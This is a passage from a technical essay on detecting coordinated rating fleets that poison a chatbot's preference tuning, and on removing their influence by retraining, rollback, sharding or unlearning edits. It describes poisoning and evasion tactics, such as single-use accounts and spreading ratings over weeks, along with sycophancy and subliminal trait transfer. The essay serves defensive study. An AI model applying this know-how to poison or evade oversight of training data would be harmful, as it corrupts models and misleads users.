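An operator can buy different phone numbers and connections for every account, but the ratings still have to teach the model the same thing. For the herbal extract, the simplest check is to list every account that liked an answer recommending it. A more general check uses the gradient of each feedback record, its pull on the model's weights. The provider can compute this itself, and then compare two accounts by the angle between their gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$:

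$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\,\lVert g_b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two accounts influence the model in exactly the same direction, and a value near 0 means their influences are unrelated.

The idea comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that two false devices could corrupt a model trained with ten honest ones. Each honest device held handwritten examples of one digit, while the false devices held 1s labelled as 7s. After training, the shared model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s. The paper's defence, FoolsGold, compares the directions of the devices' updates, taking past rounds into account, and reduces the influence of devices that keep sending similar ones. It works even when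 the number of attackers is unknown. An attacker can disguise the size of an update, but changing its direction makes the attack less effective.

This is the best argument for linking, because hiding this mark also weakens the attack. However, the evidence comes from classifiers of images, reviews and network traffic, not from chatbot ratings. FoolsGold assumes that honest devices hold different data, but honest chatbot users often agree with each other. If 100 people genuinely like the herbal extract, their ratings will pull the model in much the same direction as the fleet's, and preference tuning is supposed to learn from that kind of agreement. A shared direction therefore counts as evidence of a single operator only if some other mark supports it.

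### How the marks become groups

Older defences against fake accounts often relied on friendships. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) describes the usual assumption that fake accounts can make only a limited number of connections to real people. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) found that fake accounts on Renren were mixed in among real users instead of clustered together. Chatbot users don't befriend each other, so a provider has to build a graph from shared marks, where each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts with a mark in common.

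SynchroTrap, the system that Cao and colleagues built for Facebook and Instagram, shows the basic procedure. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as an IP address or a followed account, and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the sets of actions by two accounts, their similarity is the share of all their actions that match:

$$\text{Sim}(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

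The system removes links between accounts whose similarity is below a chosen threshold, then flags any group of still-connected accounts above a certain size. To keep the work manageable, it compares only accounts that share an address or a target, makes the comparisons daily and adds up the results each week. In August 2013 it flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security team checked a sample and found that nearly all were malicious.

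Zheng and colleagues adapted this to ratings, so theirs is the older study closest to a rating fleet. They linked Dianping users who had reviewed the same store within a set period and had both given it one star or both given it five. They then used the Louvain method to find groups with many links between members and few to outsiders. Some of these groups were neighbours who went to the same places, so they trained a classifier to tell them from paid reviewers, using features such as how the stores were spread across districts and how often one user reviewed the same store. Wang and colleagues solved the same labelling problem with much less data by clustering accounts by click-stream and using a small set of known genuine users to mark which clusters were normal.

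Newer methods put more effort into deciding how much a shared mark should count. In Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, the weight of an item, such as a hashtag or a web link, depends on how few accounts use it:

$$\text{idf}_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of accounts and $n_j$ is the number that used item $j$. Among 500,000 accounts, a subject that 50,000 of them asked about would have a weight of 2.4, and one that only 500 asked about would have a weight of 6.9. The comparison multiplies by the weight once for each account in the pair, so sharing the rare subject adds about eight times as much to the raw overlap as sharing the common one.

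Rarity isn't enough, because busy accounts overlap with nearly every other account. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each pair with randomised accounts that have the same activity levels and draw on items of the same popularity. The pair's p-value is the share of random trials that produce at least as much similarity, and a small one means that chance is a poor explanation. In data from a Cuban influence operation on Twitter, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier pair, for which chance would usually produce at least that much similarity.

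A provider then has to combine different kinds of mark. The simplest way is to draw a line between two accounts if any one kind of mark connects them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) did this with reposts, hashtags, links, wording and images, after removing the weaker lines for each, and found 11 groups containing 542 of the 49,333 users who had shown some similarity. Silva and colleagues instead multiply a pair's p-values, so several mildly suspicious overlaps can add up to strong evidence. A provider can also keep a separate graph for each kind of mark and look for groups across all of them. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) reports that this uncovers groups that a merged graph misses.

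People still have to look at the result. In the Dianping study, five students labelled a set of groups by hand to train the classifier, and a group counted as fake only if at least three of them agreed. They looked for reviews that the site had already filtered out, users who kept reviewing the same one or two stores, and sudden jumps in activity. A reviewer at an AI company would ask similar questions, such as whether forty accounts that share an address and a favourite subject belong to a fleet or to a pharmacology class. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on detecting misinformation and concluded that trust and safety work at online services remains heavily manual.

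### 125 billion chances to be wrong

Large numbers make coincidences common. If the provider's ratings come from 500,000 accounts, the number of pairs it could compare is

$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 499{,}999}{2} \approx 125 \text{ billion}$$

Suppose two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some unusual combination of device settings. About 125,000 innocent pairs would still match by chance. The 400 accounts in the fleet form only 79,800 pairs, so even if all of them matched, about 61% of the matching pairs would be innocent.

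If a second match is equally rare and independent of the first, the chance of an innocent pair having both is one in a trillion. The expected number of such pairs among 125 billion is about 0.1, so the provider would probably see none.

However, the marks are rarely independent. Two pupils in the same classroom share an address, and they are also likely to be online at the same time, on the same type of device, with the same homework question. If 1 in 100 innocent pairs that matched on the first mark also matched on the second, 1,250 innocent pairs would remain instead of 0.1. Silva and colleagues warn that their signals are not independent either, so the products of their p-values can rank accounts by suspicion but are not true probabilities. They add that overlap may reflect shared interests.

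The structure of the graph helps distinguish the fleet more than the pair counts suggest. If unrelated accounts match by chance once per million pairs, an ordinary account would have an average of 0.5 false matches, while each account in the fleet could match all 399 others. The fleet would appear as a dense cluster among scattered pairs. But this works only while false matches are rare. In a random graph, once accounts average more than one match each, chance matches start to link them into one very large group. At three matches per million pairs, the average is 1.5, and about 58% of all accounts, or 290,000 people, would end up connected. A rule like SynchroTrap's, which treats every connected set as a group, therefore needs a strict threshold. The Louvain method is less exposed to this problem because it looks for densely connected accounts, not just a path between them.

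### When each account rates only once

All these methods work better when each account does more, but each account in the herbal-extract fleet leaves only one rating. Under SynchroTrap's measure, two accounts with one action each have a similarity of either 0 or 1, so everyone who rated an answer about the extract within the same hour would match everyone else perfectly. Silva and colleagues' rarity weighting would not help, because it cancels out when an account has a single item. Two such accounts get a similarity of 1 whether they share the obscure extract or a question about the weather.

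Silva and colleagues avoid this by requiring each account to have at least ten posts and ten different items for at least one kind of signal. In one dataset of a Chinese influence operation, only 124 of the 699 accounts met this requirement. A fleet with one rating per account would be excluded entirely.

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured how much repetition matters. Their method first ignores accounts and asks whether a product's ratings over some period differ from its usual pattern by more than chance would explain. Only then does it look at who took part. An account's score is

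$$S_u = \sum_t a_{u,t}\,d_t$$

where $a_{u,t}$ is the number of ratings that account $u$ gave in period $t$ and $d_t$ is how distorted that period looked. An account that keeps turning up in distorted periods gets a high score.

To test this, the researchers took real Amazon reviews, changed six ratings in a block of 30 to five stars, and assigned the changed ratings to invented accounts. They kept the attack identical and varied only the number of ratings per account. They measured detection by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake account scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison account. With one rating per account, the ROC-AUC was 0.500, no better than chance, because every reviewer in a distorted block received the same score whether or not they had taken part in the attack. With sixteen ratings per account, it rose to 0.797. Part of that increase may reflect the fake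 accounts' greater activity, since ranking accounts by their number of ratings worked even better once each fake account had two or more. When the researchers compared accounts with identical activity, the ROC-AUC was 0.744 at eight ratings each.

Guo and colleagues exclude disposable accounts from their method. They expect operators to reuse accounts when each one is expensive, but phone verification is so cheap in many countries that operators have little financial reason to do so.

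Judging each account separately has the same problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and proposed a test of whether a user's votes fit the pattern of ordinary voters. The test flags a user if ordinary voting would produce a result that unusual less than 1% of the time. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that the site itself does something similar, comparing each user's ratings with past ones and identifying users by IP address. But suppose 5% of honest users would like an answer that recommends the extract. One such rating would then have a 5% probability, too high for the test to flag, while two independent ones would have a combined probability of 0.25%, which is below the 1% threshold. An attacker who copied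 the site's public rankings when voting on other models also easily avoided the test.

Accounts are even harder to link when organisers hire real people. On Dianping, Zheng and colleagues found organisers who paid established reviewers up to $5.98 for a review, compared with $0.30 for a new account. These reviewers had their own histories and wrote honest reviews between the paid ones, so most of them escaped the clustering. The researchers caught them by counting how often they had posted during known campaigns, which again works only if they return for more campaigns.

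A fleet that rates only once still leaves registration, network and device marks, which are much more useful if the provider narrows the search first. The first step of Guo and colleagues' method needs no account histories. A jump in favourable ratings for the extract would show up in the totals, and might lead the provider to 500 accounts, 400 from the fleet and 100 belonging to honest users. These form only 124,750 pairs. If unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a device mark, about 0.1 innocent pairs would match, instead of 125,000 without the narrowing, so one such mark would be enough to link accounts.

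The calculation assumes that the provider knows which subject to look at, that the operator's accounts share at least one mark, and that the provider can still trace ratings to accounts. The provider might find the subject by watching for sudden shifts in ratings, as here, or by tracing a change in the model's behaviour to the records that caused it, which is itself difficult.

### The logs that have to exist first

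A provider has to collect these marks before it becomes suspicious. SynchroTrap needed five fields for each action: the user's ID, the time, the type of activity, the object involved and the IP address. The analysis of Renren click-streams needed the user's ID, the time, and the type and details of each event. A chatbot provider would want the same fields for every rating, along with the sign-up time, the kind of phone number or email address, any payment details, and a device or browser identifier from both the sign-up and the rating. Above all, it needs a code in each feedback record that links it to the account.

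The provider also has to keep the logs for longer than it takes to discover an attack. Suppose an operator opens the accounts in January and submits the ratings in March. The provider trains on them in April, releases the model in June and hears about the herbal extract in August. It would need to keep sign-up records for seven months, plus however long the investigation takes. If it erased connection data after 90 days, it would lose the January addresses before it released the model. Some records have to be kept even longer, because an operator can leave accounts unused for a year before submitting ratings. A sensible minimum is to keep the sign-up data for as long as the account exists, and to keep the marks behind any rating until the provider has trained on it, released the model and watched how the model behaves for several months.

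Storing data such as IP addresses and device identifiers makes users easier to identify, which removing their IDs from ratings was meant to prevent. The provider could reduce this risk by replacing each address or device identifier with a scrambled code made with a secret key. Two accounts with the same address would still have the same code, but someone who stole the logs without the key could not easily work out the address. However, scrambling hides near matches, such as two neighbouring addresses from one hosting company, unless the provider also stores a code for the wider network.

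A provider could also link accounts early and discard the details later. SynchroTrap worked partly this way, storing daily counts of matching actions and combining them each week instead of comparing everything again. The provider could run a similar comparison every night, attach a group number to each suspicious rating and then remove the user's ID. Months later, it could delete all of a group's ratings without knowing who gave them. However, it could not test the old ratings for a new kind of mark, so any fleet that the nightly comparison missed would remain undetected.

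## The case for retraining without the fleet's data

If a provider discovers the fleet only after training, deleting all 400 ratings will not stop the model from recommending the extract. The surest remedy is exact removal, which means retraining so that the deleted ratings have no influence on the resulting model.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why no other method removes a record's influence as certainly as retraining without it. Each adjustment to the weights builds on all the earlier ones, so a rating from the first day of training slightly affects every later step. The researchers knew of no efficient way to measure how much that one rating contributed to the final model, and without such a measure the provider can't subtract its contribution. A survey also titled *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the retrained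 model as the standard for methods that need less computation, which succeed if their result is indistinguishable from a model trained without the records.

Retraining also works when the provider doesn't know everything the model learned from the ratings. The operator may have used some of the accounts to push a second claim, perhaps about a rival drug's side effects, that nobody has noticed yet. After any other repair, the provider has to test whether the unwanted behaviour is gone, and it can test only for behaviour it knows about. Retraining removes the effects of both claims if the list of accounts is complete.

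A retrained model might still recommend the extract occasionally, because it also learned from enthusiastic web pages about herbal remedies. Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because it calls for a much weaker guarantee than theirs. Someone whose medical history is in the training data may want every trace of it gone, whereas a provider with a poisoned model mainly needs the model to stop giving bad advice. Whether it is worth retraining to be certain that the fleet's data no longer affects the model depends on how much training the provider has to repeat.

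### Putting the old model back

The fastest form of exact removal requires no training. The provider can redeploy any checkpoint saved before the fleet's first rating, because the fleet had not yet influenced it.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how fast a rollback can be. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each chat) to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, and the full rollback took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

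OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said it believed that the new signal from users' ratings and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Ratings may also have helped the update pass its final test, in which OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those users seemed to like the update.

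Nobody has linked a fleet to the update, so the episode shows only that a provider can reverse a harmful update within days. It was also an easier case than the herbal extract. Flattery appears in conversations on every subject, so two days of monitoring were enough to reveal it, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. If a provider released its model in June and heard about the extract in August, restoring the older version would lose everything else that the June model had gained. The provider would also have to check that the older version predated the fleet.

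### Replaying the clean data

To keep those gains, the provider has to go back and then repeat the training without the fleet:

1. Find the earliest training step that used one of the fleet's records.
2. Load the last checkpoint saved before that step.
3. Delete the fleet's records and run the rest of the training again.
4. Test the new model and release it.

*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a study of computer-controlled physical systems, treats the result of this procedure as the ideal when judging repairs that need less computation. In *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), Abdullah X tested the procedure on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. He deleted a random 5% of the records, replayed the rest, and compared the result with a separate run in which the deleted records had no effect on training. The two models matched exactly in all 2,775,208,960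 parameters.

The replay saved almost no time, however. It took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, because one of the deleted records had appeared almost at the start. If $m$ deleted records lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, then even with a checkpoint saved immediately before the first of them, the provider can expect to repeat about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

of the run. That is half the run for one record, 95% for 20 records and 99.75% for the fleet's 400. Replay is much cheaper when the records come late. When Abdullah X deleted 1% of the records from near the end of a run, he had to repeat only 41% of the steps.

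A provider could arrange for this by training on ratings in the order they arrived, instead of shuffling them. But a recent fleet's ratings would then come last, with little honest data after them to weaken their effect.

An exact replay also requires preparation. For every small batch, Abdullah X recorded which examples it held, their order, the random seed and the learning rate. For the largest model, this log took up about 4 megabytes and a single checkpoint took 11 gigabytes, so checkpoints account for nearly all the storage. He ran all his experiments on a single graphics chip and did not show that a replay would still be exact on the many chips that a commercial model needs.

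A provider could repair a poisoned model by reshuffling the remaining ratings and training on those. The result would differ slightly from the model produced by an exact replay, but it would be just as free of the fleet's ratings. The exact replay is more useful for working out what the fleet did. It changes nothing in the original run except for deleting the fleet's ratings, so any difference between the two models comes from that deletion.

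### Redoing only the preference tuning

If ratings enter training only at the preference-tuning stage, the provider can load the checkpoint from the end of the previous stage, delete the fleet's records and run preference tuning again. The stage may be short enough that repeating all of it takes little compute.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training and evaluating an open model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took about 47 of those days, and the later stages, including preference tuning, took about nine. At that rate, the nine days cost about $440,000 if the whole cluster was busy throughout. Repeating the later stages should cost less, because the developers spent part of that time testing learning rates and other settings, and a provider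 that has already trained the model knows which ones worked.

The later stages of training can also be expensive. Cursor used more computing power on its coding model Composer 1.5 after pretraining than it had taken to pretrain the base model, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Olmo 3's developers later extended their best run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) by 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price.

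This approach also fails if the fleet's data reached an earlier stage of training, for example if a conversation about the extract became an example answer or part of the text for the next round of pretraining. The provider would then have to retrain from before that stage, which could cost nearly as much as training the whole model.

### Twenty models instead of one

Bourtoule and colleagues tried to make retraining cheaper by changing how the original training works. They call their method SISA, for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated. It has four steps:

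1. Divide the data into separate parts, called shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without sharing anything between the models.
3. Within each shard, introduce the data one slice at a time and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

To delete a record, the provider finds the one model trained on it, loads the checkpoint saved before the record's slice and retrains from there. The other models weren't trained on the record, so they don't change. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting eight records from a set of shopping data was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and deleting 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the method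 was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by about 19 points.

These savings disappear when there are many records to delete and they lie in random shards. Each of the fleet's 400 ratings has a 95% chance of missing any particular one of the 20 shards. The chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.95^{400} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one in a billion, so the provider would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Bourtoule and colleagues give a general formula for the expected number of records to retrain on, when a provider handles $K$ deletions together from $N$ records in $S$ shards:

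$$(N-K) \;-\; N\left(\frac{S-1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

The first term counts the records that remain, and the second counts those in shards that no deletion touched.

With 20 shards, deleting 400 of a million ratings would mean retraining on all 999,600 that remain. The researchers found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three deletions per shard, or 60 in total for 20 shards. Adding shards would not fix this, because halving the work would take about 577 shards of roughly 1,700 ratings each, and accuracy in the experiments dropped noticeably beyond 20 shards, even on simple tasks.

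The provider can avoid this by grouping the records that are most likely to need deleting, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest, instead of dividing the data at random. They simulated a company whose customers in three countries asked for deletion at different rates, and sorted the data by those rates. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was slightly lower (94.4%, against 95.7% with random shards).

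A chatbot provider could instead divide ratings by the week they arrived. A fleet that did all its work in one week would then affect only one shard. Or the provider could put accounts in the same shard if they share a sign-up week, a supplier of phone numbers or a network. It can do this on much weaker evidence than it would need to delete ratings, because an honest user loses nothing by being in one shard rather than another. The fleet would also influence only one model in 20 while it remained undetected.

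However, the grouping has to catch nearly the whole fleet. The table shows how many of 20 equal shards the provider could expect to retrain if the records outside the main shard fell at random among the other 19:

| Where the fleet's 400 records are | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| All in one shard | 1 |
| 396 in one shard, 4 elsewhere | 4.7 |
| 360 in one shard, 40 elsewhere | 17.8 |
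| At random in all 20 | 20 |

If the grouping misses a tenth of the fleet, most of the saving is gone. An operator who spread the ratings over 20 weeks would defeat the weekly version completely.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's formal guarantee covers only deletion requests that don't depend on the trained model. A provider breaks that condition if it picks out records because the model has started praising an extract. This could matter for privacy, since the choice of deletions might itself reveal private information. It probably matters little in practice for removing poisoning, because the retrained models have still never used the deleted ratings.

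Model size is a bigger obstacle. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls SISA's overhead prohibitive for large language models. Chatbots can't vote on a paragraph the way image classifiers vote on a label, so the provider would have to average their predictions for each next word. With 20 chatbots, it would have to run all 20 to write one reply. The provider could reduce the amount of training by sharing one pretrained model and splitting only the preference-tuning data. Bourtoule and colleagues tried something similar with a pretrained image model and 10 shards, and lost about four points of accuracy. Abdullah X also mentions S3T, a later system that keeps different parts of the data in separate small add-ons to one model. Neither approach would help if the fleet's ratings were in every part of the data.

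### Up to 144 successors in a month

All these methods become more expensive if later models inherit the fleet's influence. When a provider releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, a model can have 144 successors in 30 days, each starting from the previous one's weights. A provider that discovered the fleet after a month would have to discard all of them to be certain of removing the fleet's influence.

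Replaying the honest data wouldn't faithfully recreate those checkpoints, because Jackson and colleagues try to train each one on reactions to its own answers. Once the fleet had changed the model, honest users would be rating some answers that a clean model might never have written.

The fleet's effect might also fade over 144 updates, as the poison's effect did in Souly and colleagues' experiments when training continued on clean data. No published study appears to have tracked the effect of a few hundred ratings across that many checkpoints.

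Models can also pass on habits through what they write. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that arose without an attack. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where the reward signal tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

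Mentions of goblins then spread to chats without that personality. OpenAI explains that it reuses some of its models' answers as examples in later fine-tuning, so a habit rewarded in one round of training can appear in the training data for the next. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had dropped the personality and removed the reward signal by then, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than its predecessor did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to curb the habit.

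A recommendation for a herbal extract could spread in the same way. Suppose the model released in June recommends it, and the provider uses some of that model's answers to train the next version. Deleting the fleet's 400 ratings would then leave many more records from outside the fleet that make the same claim. The provider could filter out answers that mention the extract, as OpenAI did with creature words, but that works only if the influence is visible in the text.

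### What numbers can carry

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They later published the work in *Nature*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows the same steps. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove any output that refers to owls, then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. A control student trains on numbers from a model that was told nothing about owls.

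When Cloud and colleagues asked such students to name their favourite animal, some of them gave the teacher's preference. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on the student starting with nearly the same weights as the teacher. In that case, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other traits. Successive versions of a commercial model may well start from nearly the same weights.

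Later experiments make the effect look fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When they trained and tested Qwen with its default system prompt, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When they tested the same add-on with an empty system prompt, the share was 12.9%. When they trained and tested with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, it reached 97.9%. They could not examine OpenAI's models in this way because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

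There is also evidence that the effect can survive data cleaning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits passed through faithful paraphrases and even through text that contradicted the traits. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), many defences require the developer to know which trait to guard against.

The route closest to user feedback is selecting from existing data, without writing anything new. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Logit-Linear Selection, which keeps the records in existing preference data that best agree with a model instructed to have some trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) counts this kind of selection as another way to transmit hidden traits. An operator can't choose which honest ratings a provider keeps,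 but a provider that used an influenced model to sort its feedback might make such a selection by accident.

No one has shown a fleet's claim passing from one commercial model to the next through unrelated text, and open recommendations of the extract are a much more likely route. Still, a provider that wants the certainty of exact removal has to leave out everything the influenced models wrote, not just text that mentions the extract. It can do this only if it recorded which checkpoint produced each answer. It would also lose every honest user's rated chats since June, because each contains an answer from an influenced model.

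## The case for editing the trained model

Suppose 400 ratings from a fleet of accounts have taught a chatbot the false claim that a regional airline lost its safety licence. The airline wants the claim removed this week, and the provider has found 300 of the ratings. Retraining without those 300 would probably take days, and the new model would need testing before release. It would also learn from the 100 ratings the provider missed, and Hillel and colleagues found a measurable effect from that many.

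The provider can instead edit the trained model's weights, an approach called approximate removal. It can aim the edit at the claim, so 300 examples may be enough to weaken what the model learned from all 400. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar situation, in which someone has manipulated part of the training data and the developer has a sample of the outputs it wants to remove. The developer can try to reproduce the model that retraining would have given, or settle for making the bad answers unlikely while changing everything else as little as possible. The second option would probably satisfy the airline.

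Editing also needs little hardware. McKinney and colleagues edited a 7-billion-parameter model on a single H100 chip. The later training stages of Olmo 3, a model four to five times as large, used 1,024 H100s.

### Pushing the bad answers down

Training normally adjusts the weights to lower the loss on each record. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the bad records instead, and developers usually combine it with ordinary training (gradient descent) on good ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write the combined objective as

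$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the bad records, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is again the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the same average over the good records. With step size $\eta$, and $\nabla$ for the direction in which a loss rises fastest, one step changes the weights to

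$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}$$

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. In the simplified case with one adjustable number, the push on an answer of probability $p$ was proportional to $1-p$, so it approaches its maximum as the false answer's probability falls to zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the result on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. With two authors to forget, gradient ascent came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. Models that go too far this way produce gibberish.

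Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes this by easing off. It adapts DPO, the method that learns from a preferred and a rejected answer, by dropping the preferred one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the bad records, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now a frozen copy of the poisoned model. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the push fades. Each record's gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

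$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^\beta}$$

which starts at 1. Take a false answer of 50 tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$. Once each token has become half as likely, $W$ is down to about 0.06, and the record has almost stopped pushing.

NPO suits ratings because it needs only a prompt and an answer to discourage, and each of the fleet's records contains both. A provider that trains with KTO can use an even simpler method, which is to change a record's thumbs-up to a thumbs-down and train on it again. If likes and dislikes carry equal weight, the KTO losses for liking and disliking the same answer add up to a constant, so this is gradient ascent on the record's original loss, which levels off by itself.

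An edited model succeeds on TOFU if a statistical test cannot distinguish its answers about the forgotten authors from those of a model that never learned about them. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried for forgetting 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on good records passed this test while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

Penalising a whole answer is still imprecise, because most of its words are harmless. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) applies the penalty only to the tokens that carry the unwanted information, and reports that this still removes the information while preserving much more of the model's usefulness. In an answer about the airline, the penalty might apply to the words about the licence but not to those about its routes or baggage rules.

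### Subtracting the records' estimated effect

An influence-function update tries to calculate how the weights would differ without the bad records, and makes that change directly. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) starts from the observation that removing one of $n$ records is the same as lowering its weight in the average loss by $1/n$. For a set $F$ of bad records, the update is

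$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\sum_{i \in F} \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step small in directions where the training data constrain the weights tightly, and larger where they don't.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of 1,000 numbers. If 990 of them are 0 and the ten bad numbers are 1, the weight is 0.01. With loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ for each number $z$, the Hessian is 1 and each bad number has gradient $0.01 - 1 = -0.99$. The update gives $0.01 - 9.9/1000 = 0.0001$, while retraining would give 0. The edit therefore removes 99% of the bad numbers' effect with one addition.

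The calculation is much rougher for a chatbot. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate it. One baseline in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps a single number per weight and ignores how weights interact. McKinney and colleagues keep more of the Hessian's structure by storing two small matrices for each layer they edit. They build these matrices from good records only, add a small constant to stabilise the inverse, and choose the step size by experiment. They offer no guarantee, because the derivation assumes that training had reached the lowest possible loss, which is not true of a chatbot.

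It still works surprisingly well on TOFU. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, one step of the method, K-FADE, scored 0.85 on the statistical test, where 1 is a perfect match with the retrained model and anything above 0.05 passes. A simplified version of NPO scored 0.02. K-FADE's general usefulness score was 0.57, against 0.61 for the retrained model. But its answers about the forgotten authors could be odd. Asked what genre one of these authors wrote in, the retrained model made up an answer, horror, while a K-FADE model produced a string of garbled names.

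### Shrinking the weights that matter most to the fleet

Selective synaptic dampening looks for weights that matter far more to the bad records than to the training data as a whole, and moves them towards zero. It measures the importance of weight $\theta_i$ to a dataset $D$ by its average squared gradient, which *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) writes as

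$$I_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $|D|$ is the number of records and $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on one of them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, then apply this rule, with $D_f$ for the bad records:

$$\theta_i' = \begin{cases} \min\left(\dfrac{\lambda\, I_i(D)}{I_i(D_f)},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } I_i(D_f) > \alpha\, I_i(D) \\[2ex] \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

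The threshold $\alpha$ determines which weights shrink, and $\lambda$ sets how much of each one remains. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight 40 times as important to the bad records shrinks to a fortieth of its size, while one five times as important does not change.

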